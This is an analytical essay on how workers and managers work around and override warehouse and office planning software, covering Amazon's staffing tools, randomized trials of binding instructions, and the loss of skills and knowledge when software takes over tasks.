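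Alarms cause a similar problem. Staff at an AT&T switching station that handled communications for New York's airports had disabled the battery power alarms because too many were false, which presumably made their daily work easier. When the power failed, this and several other errors turned a manageable fault into one that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

Some workarounds are dishonest. An Amazon worker told Cheon and Erickson that people had used a false GPS location to clock in from somewhere else. Alter cites a study of stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s, when hospitals began to be paid according to the patient's diagnosis instead of the services they provided. The share of cases with the more severe and better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%. More careful diagnosis may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

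Employees may also pay for a workaround themselves. One hotel chain restricted its staff's internet connection so tightly that they struggled to keep in touch with customers. A marketing manager paid for a private network connection to use from home, and the hotel's general manager tacitly supported this. The chain's accounts would have shown the savings from the restriction but not the marketing manager's expense.

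### How repairs hide the error rate

Alter notes that workarounds can "obscure latent errors and inefficiencies" that somebody ought to correct directly. A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Let e be the share of the software's instructions that are wrong, and r the share of those errors that people repair. Then

observed failure = e(1 − r).

Suppose a WMS issues 1,000 instructions a day and 10% of them are wrong. Workers fix 90 of the 100 errors. The other 10 cause failures, such as late orders or damaged parcels, so managers see a failure rate of 1%.

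Now suppose half of the workers leave, and their replacements cannot yet recognize any of the errors. If the remaining workers still repair 90% of the errors they encounter, the share of all errors repaired falls to 45%. The failure rate rises to 10% × 55% = 5.5%, although the software has not changed. Managers may blame the new workers for carelessness, even though the workers who left had been correcting the software's errors.

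The failure rate alone does not show how good the software is. A rate of 1% could mean that 1% of the software's instructions are wrong and nobody repairs them. It could also mean that 10% are wrong and workers repair 90% of the errors, or that 20% are wrong and workers repair 95%. Without those repairs, the failure rates of the three operations would be 1%, 10% and 20%.

Workarounds can also make it hard to judge an upgrade. If a new version halves the errors from 10% to 5% and workers still repair 90% of them, the failure rate falls only from 1% to 0.5%, which may not seem worth the price. If half of the experienced workers leave at the same time and the share of errors repaired drops to 45%, the failure rate rises to 5% × 55% = 2.75%. Managers would then see almost three times as many failures as before the upgrade, even though the software makes fewer errors.

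The repairs also take time that nobody has budgeted for. If each of the 90 daily repairs takes five minutes, together they take seven and a half hours, nearly one person's shift. A company that looks only at the software's plan may think it employs one person too many.

The formula assumes that every repair works and that workers never wrongly change a correct instruction. If they also do this to 1% of the 900 correct instructions, they cause 9 more failures, and the failure rate rises to 1.9%. Some overrides clearly do harm, as at the car-parts retailer, so a company should not treat every change as a repair.

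People may also be much better at spotting some errors than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors are boxes that are too small, which packers always notice, and the other 10 are goods from the wrong batch, which they never notice. All the complaints will be about batches. The company may then spend its whole improvement budget on those, although box sizes account for most of the software's errors and all of the repair work.

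If workers make their repairs as open overrides, the company can count them and add them to the failures to estimate e. It can also check a random sample of instructions before anyone acts on them. In a sample of 300, it should find about 30 errors if e is 10% and about 3 if e is 1%. The checkers must know the goods and the building well enough to recognize a bad instruction, so the company will probably need help from the workers who have been making the repairs. They are more likely to help if they can describe their workarounds without being punished.

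## What happens when managers may no longer override

A company whose managers often override its software can study the overrides or forbid them. Amazon has considered forbidding overrides of the software that decides how many people should work at each station in its warehouses. Some managers thought they could do better than the software, but according to internal documents, they were spoiling good plans. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can see how the overridden plan would have turned out.

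### AutoFlow

Amazon's warehouse managers once used Excel and their own judgment to work out how many people each station needed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that, starting around 2014, the company flew the people who built these spreadsheets to Seattle, where software engineers studied their work and automated it. The program, AutoFlow, at first recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, because it lacked a rule the planners had probably never needed to state, that each station must be assigned a whole number of people.

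In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4, a large warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could still override the program if they saw something go wrong, but they mostly had to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, said the early message was that managers should "let the train run into the wall" so that people could learn from the crash. He believed his team would do better than the software, and found the instruction hard to accept.

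The executives had a sensible reason to ban overrides. When managers correct the software's bad recommendations, the engineers don't see the errors. Following bad recommendations exposes them but wastes labor.

AutoFlow's main error was to overreact to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and ordering them back a couple of hours later. Suppose changing stations takes ten minutes, or 20 minutes there and back. Moving a worker who would otherwise be idle for only 15 minutes then loses more time than it saves. A manager who has seen many short lulls will wait for this one to pass, but software will move the worker unless its planning model includes the time lost in moving or some other reason to ignore short changes.

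Businessweek reported that the software improved over time but gave no figures, so the article does not show whether AutoFlow ever did better than Shobe's team. Amazon also stopped keeping a troubleshooter at each warehouse and gave the job to an office in Tempe, Arizona, where employees can monitor a handful of warehouses at once. Someone watching several sites may notice a shared fault, but has to rely on the system's data and staff reports from each site. By 2021 Shobe ran the whole warehouse and said that managers relied on the software to help them make the right decisions.

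### The plan for "hard enforcement"

By 2026 Amazon was testing newer staffing tools. One, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). In July, Business Insider reported on internal documents and Slack messages about these tools. A detailed Chinese summary of its report, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), says some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automation or found ways around it.

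In its documents, Amazon treated this as a reason for more control. One stated that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). The company planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations, and one measure of success was a fall in the number of manual staffing changes. That number would fall if the software improved, but also if managers gave up or hid their changes.

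The managers complained in writing that the software recommended staff cuts after a brief drop in package volume, took people away from urgent work and would not let managers reassign idle workers. Workers could not receive new tasks while different systems synchronized. One manager blamed the automated staffing changes for packages that kept circulating through the building. The synchronization problem sounds like an ordinary software fault, which engineers could fix without a manager's judgment. Deciding which work is urgent is more likely to depend on local knowledge.

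Another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was tall and weighed 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67 and under five feet tall. Differences between workers matter, but knowledge of them does not have to stay with the manager. Amazon already measures how fast its workers complete many tasks, and those figures would be better evidence than age or size, which could easily mislead a manager.

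Some overrides probably helped a manager's own department but hurt the rest of the building. IT之家 reports that some managers wanted to keep extra workers to protect their area's productivity, and that Amazon's documents described some sites overstaffing and editing time records to hide hours. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also mentions loopholes that managers used to add staff hours. Sorting may need a worker whom packing can spare, and software with data on both departments is better placed to detect this.

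Amazon said the central premise of Business Insider's report was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. A spokesperson said some of the material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not reflect how the system currently worked. According to Amazon, the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed mainly to collect constructive criticism. Amazon also disputed the documents' estimate that Full Facility Load Balancing could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, saying it came from hypothetical models.

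Most of this denial is consistent with the documents, because a company can leave managers in charge during a pilot and still plan to restrict them later. The planning document is evidence of what some people at Amazon intended in early 2026, but weak evidence of how its warehouses run today. The messages do not show how often managers overrode the software or how often they were right.

### Why the results of followed advice mislead

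Amazon can measure some kinds of accuracy without making managers follow the algorithm, despite an argument in one of the documents that it could not truly measure accuracy without enforcement. If the software forecasts how many packages will arrive, Amazon can compare the forecast with the arrivals, whoever decides the staffing. An instruction to move a worker is harder to check, because if the manager refuses, nobody sees what the move would have achieved. Managers also do not refuse at random, so the results of the moves they accept may not show how the refused ones would have turned out.

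Suppose the software issues 1,000 instructions to move a worker. Of these, 700 are sound, and each saves 20 minutes of labor if the manager follows it. The other 300 are unsound, and following one wastes 30 minutes. If the manager overrides an instruction, the worker stays put and the company neither saves nor loses time. The table compares three groups of managers who receive the same instructions.

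| How managers decide | Sound instructions followed | Unsound instructions followed | Average saving per followed instruction | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They usually recognize unsound instructions | 630 | 60 | 15.7 minutes | 10,800 minutes |
| They follow 70% at random | 490 | 210 | 5.0 minutes | 3,500 minutes |
| They override more of the sound ones | 350 | 240 | −0.3 minutes | −200 minutes |

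If all 1,000 instructions were binding, they would save 700 × 20 − 300 × 30 = 5,000 minutes, or 5 minutes each. Only the second group's results give the correct average.

With the first group, the software looks three times as good as it is. Enforcement would cut the total saving from 10,800 minutes to 5,000, because the managers had been overriding most of the bad instructions. The company might instead multiply 15.7 minutes by 1,000 and expect the total to rise to about 15,700. With the third group, the software looks useless, although enforcement would turn a small loss into a saving of 5,000 minutes. Real managers can behave somewhat like the third group, as did the store managers who departed from their ordering system most when its forecasts were good.

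Amazon's document was therefore right that followed instructions are a poor measure of the software. But if the company enforced every instruction, it would learn that binding instructions save 5 minutes each and no longer learn how much time managers could have saved by using their own judgment. It could compare the results with the previous year's, but the orders, workers and software would all have changed.

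### Making a random sample of instructions binding

A company can measure the savings with and without overrides by making a random 200 of the 1,000 instructions binding and letting managers decide about the other 800 as before. With the first group of managers, the binding instructions would save about 5 minutes each and the others an average of 10.8, so the right to override would save an extra 5.8 minutes per instruction. The trial would add 200 × 5.8 = 1,160 minutes of labor, while enforcing all 1,000 instructions would add 5,800.

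The 95% confidence interval for the 5.8-minute difference would be about 2.5 to 9.1 minutes, so the difference would be clear despite random variation. In a real warehouse, late trucks, absences and other factors would also affect the time saved, so a trial would need more instructions to produce an equally clear result.

The company can learn more by asking managers to record whether they would override each instruction before they find out if it is binding. The first group would want to override about 62 of the 200 binding instructions, 14 of them sound and 48 unsound. Carrying out these 62 anyway would lose 48 × 30 − 14 × 20 = 1,160 minutes, or nearly 19 minutes per instruction. If managers also give their reasons, the company can make the same calculation for each reason. It might find that overrides during a brief lull save time, while overrides to keep a spare worker in the department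 waste it. It could then allow the first kind and forbid the second.

Staffing is harder to test than this example suggests, because moving one worker changes the workload at other stations. A binding instruction in packing could affect the results of a decision left to the manager in sorting. To avoid this, the company could toss a coin for each shift and make all or none of that shift's instructions binding. The trial would then take longer, because a shift with hundreds of moves would count as only one observation.

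Managers would also need a way to stop the software in an emergency. When the company evaluates enforcement, it should still count a stopped shift as a binding one. Shortly after Amazon first tried enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it. That may well have been the right decision, but judging enforcement only by the hours when it stayed on would have left out some of the hours when it worked worst.

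Hidden hours are a more serious problem. Suppose the software assigns 40 people to a shift, and the manager uses 44 but hides the hours of the extra four. The 44 people process 44,000 packages, or 1,000 each. The records show 40 people processing 1,100 each, so the software will assign 40 people the next time it forecasts 44,000 packages. Managers who lose the right to override openly have more reason to hide hours, and randomization cannot correct for hours that nobody records. The company would have to check the time records against another source, such as badge swipes at the door.

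### Managers and an algorithm in Peru

The experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency made this kind of comparison in an office. Ferreira and Cermeño León studied 1,405 cases against companies, which 95 legal analysts handled in the second half of 2023. The agency had a large backlog and had hired dozens of temporary analysts. An algorithm prepared a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen control group and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit.

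The algorithm separated the urgent cases, shuffled the cases within each economic sector, and divided them about evenly among the sector's analysts. It then chose the most valuable set of cases that each analyst had time for and scheduled them. It repeated this with 100 different shuffles, and the agency used the schedule that would finish the most cases by the end of the year. The planned time for a case depended on its sector and complexity, not on who handled it, so the algorithm allowed a new recruit the same time for a complex mining case as someone with ten years' experience.

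Analysts finished 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers by the end of December, compared with 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for sector, case complexity and the analysts' backgrounds, the researchers estimate a loss of 5 percentage points, or about 42 fewer cases finished on time among the 833 in the algorithm's group. They found no clear effect on fines or appeals, so the managers' group does not seem to have gained speed by doing worse legal work.

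The managers seem to have helped by matching cases to people. In their group, an experienced analyst's cases were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's, compared with only 3 points in the algorithm's group. Nearly all the algorithm's estimated harm was in complex cases, although this pattern was weaker in another version of the analysis. Experienced analysts did not finish more cases on time overall, after allowing for complexity and other factors, so years of experience may partly stand in for something else managers knew, perhaps who wrote well or stayed reliable under time pressure.

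The agency already had its analysts' years of experience on file. An algorithm that used this information might have recovered some of the loss without asking the managers anything. Knowledge about someone's writing would be harder to add to an algorithm. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one planning model was weak than that human managers have a permanent advantage.

The result is also uncertain. If the method of assignment made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Without the adjustments for the analysts and their cases, the estimate is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. The agency canceled 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group and 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's. If the canceled lists would have had poor results, the cancellations made the managers look better, although the remaining groups had similar caseloads and equally difficult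 cases. The managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, so they may have chosen more carefully than they normally could.

The experiment compared enforcing the algorithm's list with giving managers full discretion. It did not include managers who received the list and could change it. It separately tested suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. When managers had assigned the cases, a suggested date raised an analyst's chance of finishing on time by about 5 percentage points. When the algorithm had assigned them, the increase was about half a point, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may also have come from analysts prioritizing cases with suggested dates over the others.

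### Workers who believed an algorithm was in charge

Managers' discretion can also have a drawback unrelated to the quality of their decisions. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report a 15-day experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, separate from the company's packing trial. Half of the pickers scanned a barcode to get their lists of items from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

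The pickers who believed an algorithm had assigned their work were between 15.6% and 17.9% more productive. They also rated the process about one standard deviation fairer. The experiment covered only 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, but a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone probably does not explain it. The gains were largest among workers who said they were more sensitive to fairness.

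This experiment doesn't test whether algorithms assign work better than managers, because the assignments followed the same rule. But it shows how a company could misread the effect of taking decisions away from managers. Suppose output rises by 12% after software takes over the assignments. If workers' belief that the process is fairer raises output by 15.6%, the assignments could be about 3% worse, since 1.12 ÷ 1.156 is about 0.97. To compare the quality of the instructions, a company should therefore deliver them all in the same way, for example on the same handset, whether a manager or the software chose them.

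The Peruvian analysts showed no sign of a similar benefit. The algorithm gave them more equal workloads, but it did no better in teams where managers had distributed cases unevenly. The nature of the work may explain the difference. The Alibaba lists had about 20 items each and were equally difficult in both groups, so a manager knew little that would help in assigning them, and workers may have suspected favoritism. Legal cases differ much more, and a manager who gives the hardest ones to the most experienced analyst has an obvious reason for treating people differently.

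### What is left for managers to do

Amazon's executives have said automation should give managers more time for people. Alicia Boler Davis, who ran its fulfillment centers in 2021, told Businessweek she would love managers to spend most of their time on safety and their staff. But a company can also use the time it saves to give each manager a larger team. American logistics warehouses had about 10 workers per supervisor in 2012 and almost twice that in 2020. A former Amazon shift supervisor in Oregon, who had hundreds of people to look after, said time pressure left no chance to get to know them.

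A manager who barely knows the workers has less to add by overriding the software's plan, and one who no longer plans staffing may lose the skill. An experiment that compares managers with software several years after enforcement began could find that the software does better, partly because enforcement has made the managers worse at planning.

Managers may also remain responsible for results they can no longer control. If the software moves two people out of packing and the department misses its target, the manager may have to explain the failure to superiors who never saw the instruction. Shopifreaks suggests this is one reason it is hard to get managers to trust such software. A record of each instruction, and of any objection to it, would at least show whose decision it was.

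*Lost in Automation?* (2025) examines how algorithmic management affects relations between people at three dark stores (small warehouses that fill online orders and are closed to shoppers) in Spain. It draws on 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers. Interviewing both groups is useful because workers may still blame a manager for a schedule that the manager has no authority to change.

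## How unused knowledge disappears

A manager who stops planning shifts may slowly lose the ability to plan them. A company can lose the same ability even if none of its managers forgets anything, because people who know a job leave and newcomers never learn it if software already does it when they arrive.

Regular practice prevents forgetting, and a good handover reduces the damage when someone leaves, but neither helps when newcomers have no reason to learn. Suppose a depot has 20 drivers who plan their own routes until the company makes the software's routes binding. If a quarter of the drivers leave each year and are replaced, only about 8 of the 20 drivers working there three years later will ever have planned a route. This kind of loss is the hardest to notice because nobody's performance has to fall, and the new drivers may be very good at the job the company hired them to do.

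### A model of forgetting

Economists usually treat experience as a stock that shrinks every month unless new work adds to it:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1).

Here E(t) is the company's experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it produced the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If production stops, δⁿ of the experience is left after n months. Half is gone in about 13.5 months if δ is 0.95, and in 2.4 months if δ is 0.75.

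A company can also lose experience while it is still producing. If it makes a steady q units a month and keeps a fraction δ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience levels off at q/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.95, a factory that makes 10 units a month levels off at 200 units' worth of experience. If output falls to 5 a month, its experience gradually falls to 100.

Forgetting and departures both lower δ. For example, if 2% of the experienced workers leave each month and the others forget 1% of what they know, δ is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. When newcomers never learn, q is low. Researchers measure q by counting finished products, which makes sense if people have to use their knowledge to make them, but software can make that knowledge unnecessary. If a depot's drivers plan no routes, its q for route planning is zero, even if it delivers more parcels than ever.

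### Estimates from ships and aircraft

The best-known estimates come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' experience had faded quickly. The researcher César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, summarizes their result as a loss of 15% to 25% a month.

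Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the question with data from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month, which is hard to reconcile with zero, and Thompson's own words are the more reliable source. The new data allowed Thompson to account for changes in what the yards were building. When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, its workers need more hours, and a researcher who does not know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting.

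The evidence for aircraft is stronger. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labor that went into each L-1011, an airliner built from 1970 to 1984. By the 112th plane, Lockheed needed 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken, but then the hours began to rise. An ordinary learning curve, in which experience only accumulates, fits the data well up to the 112th plane but very poorly after it.

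Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company had laid off workers when orders fell. A model with forgetting fits the whole period, and the best estimate of δ is 0.96. Benkard also checked other explanations. A strike in late 1977 came when production was already low. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. The introduction of a new version of the plane explains part of the rise in hours per plane. When Benkard leaves this out, the estimate of δ drops to 0.952, so here too the effect of a product change can be mistaken for forgetting.

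| Estimate | Monthly loss | Experience left after a year without production | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues (as Hidalgo reports it) | 15% to 25% | 3% to 14% | 2.4 to 4.3 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson (as Hidalgo reports it) | 3% to 6% | 48% to 69% | 11 to 23 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson (lowest possibility) | 0% | 100% | Never |
| L-1011 aircraft, Benkard | 4% | 61% | 17 months |

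Benkard estimated that Lockheed's labor hours per plane were proportional to its experience raised to the power −0.63. Losing half of that experience would therefore raise the hours needed for each plane by about 55% (2^0.63 ≈ 1.55).

Benkard's data cannot separate forgetting from turnover, and Lockheed had unusually high turnover within the company. Its union contract let senior workers move into better jobs when they opened, and take junior workers' jobs during layoffs. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing positions. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. At the time, researchers had found it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all depend heavily on labor and have fairly high turnover. Warehouses and delivery fleets often fit that description, but the aircraft maker's 4% monthly loss of knowledge may not apply to warehouse pickers.

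### Paper mills

Experience can also fade when people keep their jobs but stop directly handling what they control. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff described American pulp and paper mills where operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms when computers were introduced. Operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell, and a boiler by its sound and the color of the fire, now worked from numbers on a screen.

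Zuboff called the older abilities "action-centered" skills and contrasted them with the "intellective" skills of reasoning from data. The operators gained from the change because the screens let them see parts of the process together for the first time. But the new skill partly depended on the old one. An operator with years on the floor could connect a temperature reading to a remembered fire, and might suspect a faulty sensor if the two did not match. Someone who started in the control room would have only the reading. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators must take over when the automation fails, and having only the reading would then be a serious weakness.

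### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes all three kinds of loss at a Northern European accounting firm it calls AccComp. The firm's accountants kept records of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines, and calculated how much value these lost each year. The figures for a company's accounts may differ from those for its taxes, and the differences build up over the years. The country's tax rules give little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn the task by doing it.

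In 2008 AccComp bought a program that made these calculations and produced finished tax reports. It was so reliable that the accountants largely stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. AccComp appointed one "key user" to take outside courses and teach the rest, but never tested what they had learned. An accountant the researchers call Amy remembered that she often stopped paying attention during the training.

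Seven years later, managers who wanted a simpler set of computer systems replaced the program with one that had no special functions for this work. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Sue, who had been with the firm for about 15 years, was no longer sure how to do the task by hand. Amy and another accountant had joined around the time the program arrived, so they had never learned the finer points.

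Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began to ask about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had entered the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the program had always entered them and the accountants had hardly known this was necessary. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's vendor to trace and correct the errors.

The accountants then studied tax law and the old program's manual, and worked backward from its spreadsheets to see how it had reached its results. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals of their own. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving. They could recover because the knowledge still existed in other people and in documents. But unless somebody wrote down what a delivery depot's drivers know about 5,000 front doors, new drivers would have to learn it again one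 delivery at a time.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. Good results from the software make people complacent, so they pay less attention to the task and their skill declines. The task then seems harder to do by hand, which makes them rely on the software even more. A second loop involves managers, who see little reason to pay for training when results are good and no errors are visible. Because skill is hard to measure, the researchers suggest looking for early signs in what people do. A manager could ask whether the accountants know what steps the program takes, whether they keep up with the law, and whether they check reports before sending them. At AccComp, the answer to all three questions would have been no years before anything went wrong.

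The study covers one firm and relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly about past events. It did not measure anyone's skill before or after the software change. People who have made embarrassing mistakes may prefer to blame a change of software, but outsiders did find errors in the balance sheets.

### Warehouse jobs that require less knowledge

The accountants were supposed to keep their skills, but many warehouses now design jobs that require few skills. Zanoni and colleagues found extensive evidence of this deskilling in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. A Belgian worker at a station where machines deliver the goods said, "You stop thinking after a while." A Polish consultant expected a new worker to be reasonably efficient within a week.

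The way these warehouses employ people makes it harder for knowledge to build up. At one retailer in Poland, 15 agencies supplied 80% of the warehouse workers. Workers who leave after a few months take little knowledge with them because they have had little time to acquire any. Newcomers also have fewer chances to learn from colleagues, because workers get their tasks from a device and do not need to talk to anyone. One Belgian reach-truck driver spent whole night shifts working alone.

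High staff turnover and software that simplifies jobs probably reinforce each other. A company that cannot keep its workers has a good reason to buy software that lets a beginner do the job. The software then adds to the monotony of the work, which managers blamed for their difficulty in keeping good people. Some workers, particularly students who did not plan to stay, liked having simple tasks and little responsibility.

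The warehouses also created a few skilled jobs, for example in maintenance and quality control, but usually hired qualified people from outside to fill them. One Belgian worker who had moved up from the floor to a technical job described such opportunities as rare. A technician from outside may understand the conveyor well but not know which cartons tend to jam it.

This evidence comes from interviews and mostly concerns what the jobs require. Workers can still know a great deal when their jobs require less knowledge, as the picker who objected to lifting heavy parts in the wrong order evidently did. The study does not measure how much workers knew before or after the software arrived. AI also played little part in the warehouses studied, so the deskilling came from older, simpler software.

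### How AI advice could erode shared knowledge

Workers in these warehouses learn less because their employers give them less to decide. People may also choose to learn less because good advice is available. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this choice mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge that is useful to everybody, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. In their model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without the general knowledge needed to interpret it.

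When people put effort into learning about their own case, they also learn something general that others can use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair one system, but a public note on the fix may help thousands of other engineers. The engineer gains almost nothing when others use the note. People in the model therefore ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.

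In the model, AI gives people advice about individual cases. The better the advice, the less people gain from finding things out themselves, so they put in less effort. Each person is better off at the time, but their effort also supplied general knowledge, which makes the facts about a case easier to use. As that knowledge shrinks, people gain even less from making the effort.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If people make a total effort E, the next period's precision X′ follows from

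1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + s.

The constant c measures how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds. The term s is the uncertainty added each period because the world changes, for example when a new disease appears. Without new effort, old knowledge goes out of date, much as experience fades in the model of forgetting.

Whether general knowledge can disappear altogether depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues model the cost of an effort e as e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. If α is close to 1, a small drop in the benefit of effort leads to a large drop in effort. They show that a community with almost no general knowledge will lose the rest if α is below 1.25 and will begin to recover if α is above it.

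The reason is that when X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). That power is 2 when α is 1.25 and 2.5 when α is 1.2. If α is 1.2 and people are making just enough effort to maintain X, a fall in X to a quarter of its level reduces the effort they need to 1/16 of what it was. But they choose only 1/32 of their former effort, so X falls further. If α is 1.5, the power is 1, and after the same fall people choose a quarter of their former effort, which is four times what they need, so X rises.

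When α is below 1.25, general knowledge can collapse, but the community may also have a stable state with plenty of it, which lasts as long as knowledge stays above a tipping point. More accurate AI widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse. Past a certain accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears, and the community loses its general knowledge wherever it started. If α is above 1.25, AI reduces general knowledge without destroying it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example of this less dangerous case, since people in them keep learning whether or not AI could advise them.

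The result depends on several assumptions besides a low α. In the basic model, AI supplies no general knowledge, and people cannot learn about their own case without also learning something general. Acemoglu and colleagues relax both assumptions. If AI adds some general knowledge, the community keeps some, though it may be little. If people can choose what to learn, the danger remains as long as they cannot fully separate case-specific knowledge from general knowledge. The first assumption looks weak in science, where AI has already helped researchers design new proteins. It is more plausible for tasks like handling awkward parcels, which AI can learn about only if someone reports what happened.

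In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate. According to the MIT Stone Center, the best policy of this kind would start with a moratorium to rebuild general knowledge and then permanently cap accuracy. A regulator would need to know roughly where the tipping point is, and nobody has estimated it.

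Some evidence supports the first steps of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to generative AI. Wikipedia also lost readers and new writing in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But less activity does not necessarily mean less knowledge, because many of the missing questions may already have been answered.

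The model fits a scattered community better than a company. An employer benefits from everything its workers teach each other, so unlike any single user of Stack Overflow, it has a reason to pay them to learn. AccComp shows that an employer may still fail to pay for that learning. The company had a trainer and software with built-in explanations, but it let its accountants decide how much to learn, and they reasonably decided that they did not need to know much.

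### Was the lost knowledge still needed?

People have always lost skills to better tools, and keeping every old skill would waste time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who cannot change gears by hand because their cars do it for them. Similarly, warehouse pickers lose little when they no longer remember where everything is if the goods keep moving. Athow (2025) contrasts dropping obsolete tasks with losing abilities that employees still need when automation fails.

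Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that AccComp's manager for accounting still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm later tried to add some of the old automation to its new system. It wanted its accountants to understand the figures they signed without going back to doing everything by hand. Nobody has calculated whether the time saved over seven years was worth more than the cost of the errors and retraining.

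Seven years without trouble did not show that the knowledge was obsolete, because the program was doing the work. A company can find out more by asking when it might need the knowledge again, such as during a breakdown, after a change of supplier, or whenever a person has to judge whether the software is right. It should also ask how quickly it could relearn the task or hire someone who knows it. A company can learn tax rules from books or hire a consultant who knows them, but no consultant knows which of a depot's customers will accept a parcel at the back gate.

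A company can also test workers by giving them past instructions, some containing known errors, and counting how many errors they catch. Repeating this every year with similar cases will show whether the number is falling, and whether long-serving workers or newcomers account for the fall. The company can also repeat Alur and colleagues' test, which shows whether people's predictions add anything to the software's data. If drivers' predictions used to help and no longer do, either the drivers know less or the data have improved. The software's mistakes can help show which. If it still misses the delays that drivers used to predict, the company has lost knowledge it could still use.

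Even useful knowledge may cost more to keep than it is worth. Suppose a depot's 20 planners and drivers each spend an hour a week practising planning routes by hand, for 50 weeks a year at €25 an hour. The practice costs €25,000 a year. The software fails for three days once every four years, and a normal day's deliveries are worth €60,000. During a failure, staff who have practised can deliver 70% of the parcels, compared with 30% for staff who haven't. Practice then saves 3 × €60,000 × 40% = €72,000 per failure, or €18,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

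If only 10 people practice, the cost falls to €12,500. If the depot could then deliver 60% of the parcels during a failure, practice would save €54,000 per failure, or €13,500 a year, slightly more than it costs. These savings come only from breakdowns. People who can plan a route may also notice a bad one on an ordinary day, and if each of the 10 prevented one €100 mistake a month, that would save another €12,000 a year.

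## Putting workers' knowledge into the software

A depot can pay its drivers to keep practising, or try to get what they know into the software before they leave. Amazon built AutoFlow by studying the people who made its staffing spreadsheets, and Alibaba trained a model on the changes its packers made to prescribed boxes. Both companies learned mainly from what workers did, so they did not need workers to explain every decision. An attempt involving delivery routes is the best documented, because Amazon released its data and the winners of a public competition published their method.

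### Amazon's routing challenge

Amazon's planning software computes a route for each driver, but drivers often depart from it. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, one reason is that drivers know which stops they can conveniently serve together. In 2021 Amazon and MIT invited researchers to predict the routes that experienced drivers would take. The challenge drew 229 teams, and 45 entries reached the final, according to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*.

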